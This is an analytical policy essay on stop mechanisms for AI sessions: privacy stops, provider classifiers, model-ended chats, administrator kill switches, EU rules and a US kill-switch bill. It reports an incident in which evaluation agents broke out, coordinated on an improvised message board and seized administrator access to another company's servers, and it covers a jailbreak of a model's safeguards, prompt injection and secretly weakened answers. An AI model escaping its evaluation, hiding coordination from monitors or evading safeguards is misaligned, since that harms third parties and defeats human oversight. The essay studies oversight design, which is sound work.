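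Other cases are at an earlier stage or have gone the other way. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, written before the August ruling, found no decision on the merits in the suits against the notetaker companies Otter, Granola and Fireflies. The August ruling did not decide the merits either. *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that in October 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Google had broken the state's privacy act by training its AI through customer-service software it supplied to Home Depot. It is too early to say how the courts will ultimately rule.

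The Otter ruling gives companies only limited reason to build a stop button. If the legal risk comes largely from reusing conversations for training, a vendor can reduce it by ending that reuse while the notetaker keeps recording. This would not help a participant who doesn't want a transcript of what she said to exist.

### Reading private material in order to protect it

The main objection to privacy stops is that a detector has to inspect the material it is supposed to protect. It must read the attachment to find a health number in it. This is a practical concern with Anthropic's browser agent. When the agent works on its own, an automated check screens each action for risk and hidden malicious instructions. The check can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. This safety measure could therefore cause a screenshot of a patient's file to be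 kept after the task ends.

One reply is to run the detector on the user's device, as Microsoft does with Recall, so that the provider doesn't need to receive the material to check it. This works well for the user's own data, but it may not reassure a patient whose letter stays on the manager's laptop. It also doesn't help when an agent runs in the cloud, because the material has already left the device. Errors matter more when a detector controls what leaves the device. In the Google case, according to the plaintiffs, false activations led to recordings that Google passed to outside contractors.

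The software can avoid reading the material if it detects the privacy condition from the site's address or a setting. Chrome can compare an address with its list before the agent sees the page. OpenAI's retired Atlas browser had a per-site setting that kept ChatGPT from reading a site's pages, and OpenAI suggested using it for sites with financial or medical data. An address can also reveal private information, as a cancer clinic's might, but much less than the page does.

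This method is crude. The manager's mailbox is a single site that holds both supplier invoices and patient letters, so the method would either block the agent's whole job or miss the attachment.

The third reply is to inspect the material and keep none of it, recording only that page two contained a health number. Losing the evidence usually does less harm than keeping a second copy of the patient's file would. Another retired product provides a precedent. Its help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, says the agent captured no screenshots while the user had control of the browser to enter a password.

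The objection is weaker when the session would have read the same data anyway. The clinic's agent has to open the attachment to forward it, so a check that runs in the same place and keeps no copy exposes very little extra information about the patient. The objection is much stronger when the detector needs data that the session doesn't. A notetaker can transcribe speech without identifying every speaker by voice, and a chat assistant can answer most questions without tracking its user's location. In cases like these, it is usually better to ask people whether the condition applies than to monitor them for it.

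### What a bystander may end

In the clinic's backlog, the patient's claim is easy to limit. She has no stake in whether the supplier gets an answer, so she needs only the right to end her own part of the session by holding back the one attachment.

It is harder to exclude one person from a recording. If one of five people in a meeting objects, the software might leave her microphone out of the transcript, but the transcript will still show the others answering her, repeating her points and using her name. California's rule makes it unlawful to record a confidential conversation if any participant refuses, so each participant in effect has a veto over the recording. The meeting can still continue with somebody taking notes by hand.

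The right to leave an AI session is of little use to a caller who doesn't know who is receiving her conversation, or who would lose access to the service by leaving. Bleicher and Landis describe a suit by a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. The notice she heard said that the call would be recorded, but she alleges that it didn't tell her an outside AI company was receiving the conversation and using it for its own purposes. If she had known, she could have hung up and gone without her order. A patient who hangs up on a clinic could go without an appointment, so the clinic would need to offer her another way to get through, such as a person.

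Gmail users have more control over Google's Gemini assistant than the people who write to them, who cannot turn it off. In July 2026, a court dismissed a complaint about Gemini in Gmail and other services, partly because the plaintiffs could turn off the features they objected to and so had no standing to seek an injunction.

A bystander may also want to end a session that someone else depends on. A deaf participant may be following the meeting through live captions from the same tool, and stopping it would shut her out of the conversation. Captions that disappear as soon as people have read them would mostly meet both her need for access and the bystander's claim to privacy. They might not remove the legal risk, because, as Bleicher and Landis point out, a third party that captures a meeting in real time may still need notice and consent.

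A general power for bystanders to end sessions would be dangerous in private life. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to leave a violent partner, and she names him and describes his conduct without his consent. If that entitled him to stop the session, he could use a privacy rule to keep her from getting help. People should not be able to control what a user writes about her own life because she mentions them. A bystander has a much stronger claim when a device is capturing her own voice or image. If the software can't leave her out of the recording, her objection should stop the entire recording.

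## The case for automatic stops when a policy is broken

Suppose an AI drafts an email asking a clinic's staff to confirm their passwords. The draft contains no patient data, so a privacy trigger wouldn't stop it, and the manager using the AI hasn't objected. The email could harm staff who answer it, but they can't see the session, so they can't stop it either. Holding the email back requires a rule written before the session began and software that checks drafts against that rule.

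There are several possible explanations for the draft. An intruder may have taken over the manager's account and be using the agent to phish her colleagues. One of the forty emails may have contained hidden instructions to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent may have drifted from its task while the manager was at lunch. Or the clinic may really be changing its password system. An intruder won't press Stop, and the manager can press it only if she sees the draft before it goes out.

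When the user intends harm, the provider is often the only party that can both see the request and refuse it. The potential harm grows with the model's abilities. Anthropic judged in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for its June 2026 models that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Someone who has spent five hours with an AI companion may also be too absorbed to see a reason to stop. This is the weakest argument for automatic stops, because the software would overrule an adult about her own conversation, and ending it abruptly can hurt someone in crisis.

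The case for automatic stops is much stronger when an agent acts faster than people are checking what it does. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of the July 2026 break-out, which led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents found working credentials for the platform on 10 July and were running commands on its servers a day later. By 12 July they had administrator-level access across several of its clusters. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July.

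People had an earlier chance to intervene. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. An automatic rule would have stopped it without waiting for their decision, but only if someone had written a rule that covered agents messaging each other.

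OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, and a known attack is easier to catch than a new one.

Stops of any kind seem rare when AI causes harm. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. The figure probably overstates the problem, because an incident that someone stopped early may never reach a database. Where a stop was possible but absent, economic and informational harms mostly involved a lack of legal authority, while agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop, which automatic stops can supply.

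### From a rule to a response

A provider's usage policy is written for people, and a ban on helping with cyberattacks doesn't settle how software should handle a request to check a program for flaws. Someone has to turn the ban into categories, with examples of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists scanning source code for vulnerabilities as permitted, while scanning compiled programs may trigger a safeguard. This is a reasonable proxy for intent, since developers usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. But some honest security researchers have only the compiled version, so their scans may trigger the safeguard too.

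A classifier then scores the session against each category. It can examine the user's requests, the model's replies or an agent's actions so far. An email asking staff to confirm their passwords is ambiguous by itself, but much less so if the agent has just built a copy of the clinic's login page on an outside website.

Some classifiers read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, instead of its text. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a probe on Opus 5 that does this and passes anything suspicious on for a further check. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with more stages for the company's internal work. Activation classifiers run at every token, or fragment of text, and send possible problems to increasingly thorough automated investigators, which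 examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity.

Checking in stages saves money because the thorough checks cover only a small part of the traffic. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The software next compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the score is an accurate probability, *p*, that the session breaks the rule. Let *H* be the harm from letting a real breach through and *C* the harm from stopping a session that doesn't break it. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, so the threshold should be *C* / (*C* + *H*). If a successful phishing email would do nineteen times as much damage as wrongly delaying an honest one, the software should hold the draft whenever the probability is above 5%. If closing the manager's account by mistake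 would do as much damage as the phishing, the threshold for closing it should be 50%.

Real scores are seldom accurate probabilities, and nobody can reliably quantify the harm from a biological weapon. But the calculation shows why a provider needs several responses of increasing severity. Weak evidence can justify a warning, and somewhat stronger evidence can justify refusing one request or handing it to a less capable model. Ending the session requires stronger evidence than that, and suspending the account requires even more.

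The right response also depends on where the danger comes from. Handing the clinic's draft to a weaker model would be pointless, since almost any model can write a convincing phishing email. Holding the draft and asking the manager about it would be easy, but it wouldn't help if the person at the keyboard is the intruder.

Providers take account of who is asking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic uses "account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks, and its verification programmes give approved security and life-science organisations wider access. These measures should reduce mistakes, but two people can get different responses to the same request, and Anthropic's help page doesn't list the signals.

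### Fable 5 and the weaker model

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example of a policy response that stops short of a shutdown. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported its launch on 9 June. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 is the same model, but with classifiers that divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

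Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a classifier flags a request, the software runs it again on an Opus model, currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice, and the reply is labeled with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the flagged message may then trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation.

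Users can turn this switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit her message or send it to the weaker model herself. If Opus has also blocked the request, she can still edit it and try again.

For an honest user, having a less capable model answer a flagged request is usually better than a refusal. A student who asks about toxins still gets an answer, and the model can probably handle the question. Someone planning an attack gets only the help that Anthropic already offers through that model. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because the classifiers catch those requests. That evidence is the company's own, and the workaround that led the government to suspend access in June showed that the classifiers had gaps.

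The safeguards are also broad. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. Its classifiers check the user's messages as well as the files, search results and memory that the model reads, so the clinic's manager could lose the stronger model because of an attachment she hadn't opened.

Broad safeguards also make the model harder for outsiders to study. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or Anthropic's software sent them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their confidential tests because users had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

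Developers who build their own agents on the model have to set up the fallback for diversion themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the standard web status code for success, along with a separate stop reason. A developer who checks only the status code could mistake the block for a finished answer, and an email agent built that way might mark a message as handled when nobody had replied to it.

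Anthropic originally handled one kind of request in secret. Safeguards on the development of advanced language models "will not be visible to the user", according to the system card, as quoted by Silicon Canals. Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer instead of handing the request to Opus. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours of the release from researchers and developers, who argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell her that it won't.

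The critics of secretly weakened answers were right. A user who gets one can't challenge it or go elsewhere, and she may base other work on it. Even an abrupt shutdown would be more honest, although a visible notice helps a determined rule-breaker work out what is allowed. Anthropic's help page now lists these requests among those that switch visibly to Opus.

### When the model ends the conversation

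On Fable 5, separate software decides when to divert a request. A provider can also let the model itself end a chat. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (15 August 2025) announced this ability for both models in the company's consumer chat apps.

Claude may end a conversation only when the user explicitly asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic directs it not to end a conversation when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

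Anthropic's main reason for giving Claude a way out of abusive conversations was the model's possible welfare. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but regards the option as a precaution with little downside. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress when users sought harmful content, including sexual content involving minors and information that would enable large-scale violence. It also tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it had the option.

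After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it. She can start another chat immediately, and her other conversations are unaffected. She can also edit an earlier message in the closed conversation and continue from there, so she doesn't lose long-running work.

Claude's ability to end a conversation is a weak defence against misuse, since a determined user can be back within seconds. It is better suited to its stated purpose of getting the model out of an abusive exchange. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes how a reporter tried to provoke the model into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting. One attempt proves little, but the result is consistent with Anthropic reserving the feature for extreme cases.

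Claude may also end a chat at the user's request, which is a user stop even though the model carries it out. This works well enough for a conversation, but the incident with Summer Yue's inbox shows the danger of relying on the model to obey when an agent is deleting email.

A model that decides when to end a chat can use the whole conversation. It may be able to tell a novelist writing a cruel character from a user who is being cruel, where a crude filter would stop both. But attackers target this judgement. If a user persuades the model that a harmful request is harmless, the model has no reason to end the chat.

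When other people's safety is at stake, a provider shouldn't rely on the model alone. A separate classifier can stop a reply even when the model would have continued it, and on Fable 5 it can do so partway through. Attackers can fool classifiers too, but they also have to get past the model's own refusals.

Teaching models to stop by themselves is still worthwhile. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. According to OpenAI, those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Agents that gave up on a hopeless task would have had much less reason to break into anything. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

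### The user's conduct and the agent's

If the clinic's manager did ask for the phishing email, the provider should refuse the request and may have to suspend her account if she keeps trying. If the agent produced the draft without her asking, the provider should stop the agent and tell her at once, since she is probably the best person to review the draft.

OpenAI uses different safeguards for malicious users and for the model's own unauthorised actions in Astra, the first model it rates as having "Critical" cyber capability. It relies on refusals, misuse classifiers and later investigation of accounts to counter malicious users. It guards against the model's unauthorised actions with a separate monitor, which checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops suspicious activity.

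When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. Elsewhere, such as in the interface developers use to build their own products, the task stops, which is sensible because there may be nobody present to ask. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity.

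It is hard to find out who was responsible for breaking a policy. A prompt injection can make an agent act exactly as if a malicious user had instructed it. If the provider wrongly blames the user, it locks out a victim who needs access to see what happened. But if an intruder is using the account and the provider blames the agent, it may ask the intruder to approve a phishing email he requested. The harness can help by recording which instructions came from the user's account and which came from an email or web page, although that record can't show whether someone has stolen the account.

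While the provider is still unsure, it should stop the action without suspending the account. Holding the draft protects the staff no matter who was responsible for it, but suspending the manager helps only if she, or someone using her account, is the problem.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

In August 2026, OpenAI set out a plan for misbehaving agents that goes further than pausing for the user to review. It applies first to training and testing inside the company. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its automated investigators find something concerning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

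The important change since June is that doubt should now lead to a pause by default. But the procedure still depends on staff following it, and a team that wants its experiment to finish may be quick to find an innocent explanation.

An agent can also do a lot in 30 minutes. The timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows agents exploiting a flaw to obtain an administrator's access token at 20:15 on 26 June and creating two administrator accounts by 20:37. If the alert and the human check each took the full 30 minutes, the agents could have done this twice before anyone had to pause them. Goryachev (2026) points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that OpenAI has not given an overall time from the first alert to the agent being stopped.

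OpenAI is working on a way to terminate an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short period. It is also building tools to halt many runs at once by workload, agent or type of evaluation. It is building a framework that sets a response for each kind of misbehaviour and is meant to specify who can pause or terminate activity and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", an aim it repeated in a September letter to members of Congress. A Reuters report on the letter, published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*, describes the work as still in development. OpenAI's Astra monitor already stops some tasks in its products automatically, so the main change would be to let software halt the company's own most serious experiments without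 waiting for staff.

Anthropic is concentrating more on testing whether monitors can detect sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Both kinds of work are necessary, since an automatic stop can't respond to something the monitor has missed. But it would be a mistake to wait for a near-perfect monitor before introducing automatic stops when a false alarm only pauses a test and a missed violation may let agents into another company's servers.

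### A legal duty to suspend users

Most policy stops enforce a company's own rules, but China has made some of them a legal duty. Article 14 of its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, covers providers that discover someone using their service for illegal activity. They must take steps such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or ending the user's service. They must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

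These measures closely match those that companies elsewhere have adopted voluntarily, but a Chinese provider can't quietly keep a paying customer who is using its service to commit fraud. The provider still has to judge whether the user's activity is illegal, and because it must report its finding, a mistake could harm the user much more than losing her account would.

Few governance instruments impose any binding duty to stop AI systems. Perez examined forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found such a duty in only seven. Elsewhere, a provider that suspends a user usually relies on the terms the user accepted at sign-up.

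### The provider as rule-maker, judge and enforcer

When a private company stops a session for breaking its policy, it has normally written the rule, judged the breach and carried out the penalty. In most other settings, people would want to separate these powers. Goryachev makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's shutdown plan, under which a private company sets the conditions for stopping a system it built, on a timetable it controls.

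The complaint is strongest where the rule also protects the company's business. Anthropic's classifiers block attempts to extract its models' reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a model. They also divert some work on building advanced language models. Anthropic can give safety reasons for both rules, but it would have commercial reasons to want them even if they made nobody safer. It is not reassuring that the rule it at first enforced in secret was the one on building rival models.

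Anthropic also bills users for requests that its classifier blocks before any reply appears, if they fall under biology, model development or attempts to extract reasoning. It says this disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that its rates of wrongful blocks are lowest in these categories. A biologist whose honest question is wrongly blocked can still be charged.

Companies may be more lenient with themselves. OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert. When members of Congress later asked the company about the incident, its response didn't include a log of the hack. Greg Casar, one of those members, complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had met the standard of openness he wanted (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

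Speed and knowledge are good reasons to let providers stop sessions automatically. Nobody else can examine every request as it arrives, and no court could rule on a suspicious tool call before it runs. A provider that has seen the same attack in a thousand accounts can recognise it in the next one, while each user sees only their own session. If providers had to wait for an outside decision, most stops would come too late.

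They can also point out that most of their responses are mild. When Fable 5 is replaced by Opus, the user is told and can switch back. Users can report a wrongful block, and organisations with a legitimate need can apply for wider access. Anthropic says it uses these reports to narrow its safeguards. If the only penalty were an answer from Opus, there would be little need for an independent judge.

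This reply is convincing for a diverted request or a paused task, but much less so for a suspended account. A clinic that has moved its appointments and correspondence onto one provider's agent can't easily switch providers the same afternoon, and the person who needs to challenge the suspension may have lost the records she would use. A provider should still be able to suspend an account immediately when it sees an attack in progress. But it should tell the user which rule it applied and keep the evidence, and someone outside the team that made the decision should be able to reverse it.

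## The case for administrators and governments holding the switch

A provider that suspends the manager's account knows the customer only through its logs. The clinic's IT administrator knows more, because she set the agent up, gave it access to the mailboxes and can see its activity in all of them. Suppose drafts asking staff to confirm their passwords appear in three managers' sessions on the same morning. Each manager sees one odd email and may delete it. The administrator can see all three, and together they are good evidence that somebody is attacking the clinic.

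She also controls the credentials the agent needs, so she can cut it off from the mail system even if the Stop button fails. Her employer will usually have to pay for the damage, as the airline did in *Moffatt*. It would be unreasonable to hold the clinic liable for the agent's emails while leaving it no way to stop them when the manager is on holiday.

An administrator sees many sessions but knows little about each one. She can't know about the phone call that made the supplier email a mistake. If she stops an agent because its traffic looks unusual, she may interrupt work the manager had good reason to request. Administrators therefore have a good claim to share the power to stop sessions with users, but not to hold it alone.

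### A switch that waits for an administrator

Okta sells software that companies use to manage logins for staff and AI agents. Its kill switch for agents is entirely manual. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, and then the authorisation server, which issues the tokens that the agent presents to other services. After that, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but those it already has keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

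As of June 2026, policy violations, anomalous behaviour and signals from a running agent do not trigger this switch, according to Okta. Companies that want a faster response have to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for their staff. Okta plans to add automatic triggers but hasn't released any.

The advantage of a manual switch is that a classifier's mistake can't take the clinic's agent offline in the middle of the morning. But somebody has to see the alert, decide it is serious, find the instructions and work through the steps. A small clinic probably has nobody to do this at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. If the administrator forgets about the existing tokens, she may believe she has stopped an agent that can still send email.

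The switch also disables the whole agent rather than one session. If a single agent serves the entire clinic, disabling it to stop the phishing drafts will also stop the appointment reminders. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more disruption. An administrator with only a broad switch has a reason to hesitate, so she would probably act sooner if she could halt one session without affecting the others.

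### Who gets the EU's stop button

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for stopping an AI system between its provider and its deployer. The stop-button rule, Article 14(4)(e), applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and probably wouldn't cover the clinic's email agent. The provider must build a high-risk system so that a human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The deployer must ensure that someone oversees the system, largely by following the provider's instructions. The deployer therefore appoints the person who can use the button, who might be an administrator, a supervisor or the person using the system.

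Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use of the system when it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty goes beyond any one session, so an employer who noticed a recruitment tool rejecting older applicants could not comply just by closing the session where she noticed it.

Perez objects that the Act does not settle who may order a suspension, what evidence it requires or when use may resume. The Act also does not provide for a stop that fails, comes too late or turns out to be unjustified. "Reason to consider" sounds like a low threshold, but a cautious employer and a busy one could read it very differently. Leaving the details to deployers makes some sense, since a hospital and a bank make decisions in different ways. But a deployer that has never decided who may order a suspension may have to work it out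 during an emergency.

### Letting anyone recommend a stop

California's rule for oil refineries shows how an organisation might divide this authority. US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", because abruptly halting a process under heat and pressure can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Other employees have a much weaker power. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, a worker may refuse a task that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him, but his refusal does not shut down the refinery.

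Under the California rule that Perez describes, a worker who sees a safety hazard can also recommend a halt to the unit's operator, who can then order it. This lets workers who don't know how to shut a unit down alert the operator to problems the operator may have missed.

The same division would suit an agent that the whole clinic shares. A receptionist who takes three calls from patients confused by the same email could recommend a halt, and the administrator could check what else depends on the agent before ordering the halt. The arrangement is less useful for an agent that works for one person, since the manager already knows enough to stop her own agent. The arrangement also fails if the administrator doesn't act on the recommendation.

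### Trained people who keep going

Evidence from aviation suggests that even trained people often don't stop when they should. An approach is unstable when an aircraft nears the runway outside set limits, for example too fast or too high. The pilots should then go around, which means abandoning the landing and trying again. Perez cites research for the Flight Safety Foundation, which found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. Pilots nearly always continue, even though they have the training and authority to stop and their own lives are at risk. Most of these landings presumably end safely, which may make the rule seem less important the next time.

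An administrator who watches an AI agent usually has less at stake and a vaguer rule to follow. Automation bias may lead her to trust the agent when it is wrong. People also override systems that are right, a mistake known as algorithm aversion. Perez draws on Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that these policies legitimize the algorithms by relying on a check that people can't perform. The overseer can then become what other researchers call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame without having had real control.

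The 3% figure may not apply to AI. Pilots decide in seconds, and a go-around takes effort and causes delay. An administrator can often pause an agent for ten minutes with almost no disruption. But the OpenAI staff who received the June alert also had time to think, and they let the evaluation continue.

Airlines and manufacturers have responded to the problem with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. AI developers can go further. Perez points out that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before calling a person. If the clinic's administrator is asleep, an agent designed this way stays halted until she wakes up.

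### What reported incidents show

Perez's study of AI incidents is the broadest evidence on who stops harmful AI, and it found that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of cases. Two language models from rival laboratories independently classified entries from the AI Incident Database, using a protocol fixed in advance. They recorded what stopped the system and who stopped it. If nothing did, they assessed whether anything could have.

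Setting the protocol in advance made it harder to adjust the categories to fit a preferred result, and using models from two companies reduced the influence of quirks in either company's models. But models trained on largely the same text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

In the study, legal authority is missing in some cases, such as deepfakes and fraud, and technical means are missing in others, such as vehicles and robots. This is a good argument for government involvement, because a legislature can both grant authority and require companies to build controls.

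Stops also became more common as systems became more autonomous. This is compatible with the finding that autonomous systems tended to lack the means to stop, because that finding covers only the incidents in which nobody intervened. Stops may also be more common because the harm from autonomous systems is easier to see. People notice at once when a robot injures someone, while a biased score can affect people for years without their knowing.

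The study provides little evidence about sessions, because one incident might involve a single chat or thousands of sessions over several months, and the database doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. It therefore can't show how often users or administrators end sessions in time, or which of them does it better. A model also had to judge from a written report whether someone could have stopped an incident, which meant making a judgement about an event that never happened.

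### Why governments claim the power

An administrator has authority only over her organisation's systems, but an agent may act outside them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own servers without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to trace the intrusion to its agents. Perez argues that the developer, the deployer and the companies that run the infrastructure can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it. A government could give orders to all of them. It also doesn't lose revenue when a popular model goes offline, so it may be more willing to act than the company selling the model.

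Officials would still have to know what to order. Feldgoise and colleagues say this requires finding out, among other things, where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention. A network operator could block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data centre could disconnect one chip or shut down entirely. If somebody is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block that person's access, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require broader action by several companies.

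In other industries, lawmakers have given officials varying power to stop dangerous operations. According to Perez, a US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days if going to court isn't feasible. The EU's Seveso Directive, which covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals, requires governments to ban a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

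The United States had no comparable law for AI in June 2026. An executive order on frontier AI, signed early that month, did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models or specify who could order a company to halt one. A few days later, the government used export controls to act against two of Anthropic's models.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

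Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Perez notes that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis.

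The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available. Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that evening that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply shortly before 9:58 pm Eastern time and an error message at 9:59 telling him to use Opus 4.8 instead. He lost access between one message and the next, more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived. Other users may have lost access at different times.

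Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Nobody had told the company of a bypass that led to harm. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, no frontier developer could release a new model. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

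Anthropic later tested the exploit from the Amazon report on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 gave very little protection, because an attacker could have switched to another model. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and the government has published no evidence to compare it with. An official could reply that, three days after the release, nobody knew what else the bypass might allow. That is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for a suspension of almost three weeks.

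On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so users got the model back with stricter automatic stops than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

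If a company knew its users' nationalities, it could avoid withdrawing a model from everyone next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, advises developers to consider whether they need nationality controls. But everyone who wanted to use a chatbot might then have to prove their citizenship first, and the company would be collecting a lot of personal data to prepare for an order that may never come.

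Governments can also delay a model's release without issuing an order. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Perez writes that the company complied under protest and that the request rested only on voluntary agreements. The request delayed people's access to a new model but ended no sessions, since nobody outside the company had started using it.

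### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain stop controls and would let the Department of Homeland Security order their use.

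| Part of the bill | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Systems and companies | AI systems developed with computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices; companies that offer them to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year |
| Required controls | The ability to stop the model running, end users' access, suspend an account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down |
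| Incidents that allow an order | Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage; a system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism; loss of control |
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
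| Maximum penalties | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |
| Review | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, with a decision due in five days; a petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order |

The smallest company the bill covers would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI systems, so each day of defying an order could cost it about two weeks' revenue. The penalty would be much easier for the largest providers to bear.

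For sessions, the bill's control over individual accounts matters more than the shutdown of whole models, which gets most of the public discussion. A company would have to be able to suspend a user whom it or the Secretary identified as a risk, whether of a serious incident or of a breach of the law or the company's own terms of service. The Secretary could give an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, but the order could then include any of the listed controls. An official could therefore have one clinic's account suspended while everyone else's kept working. This would allow a much narrower stop than the one in June, but it would also make it easier to single out a political opponent.

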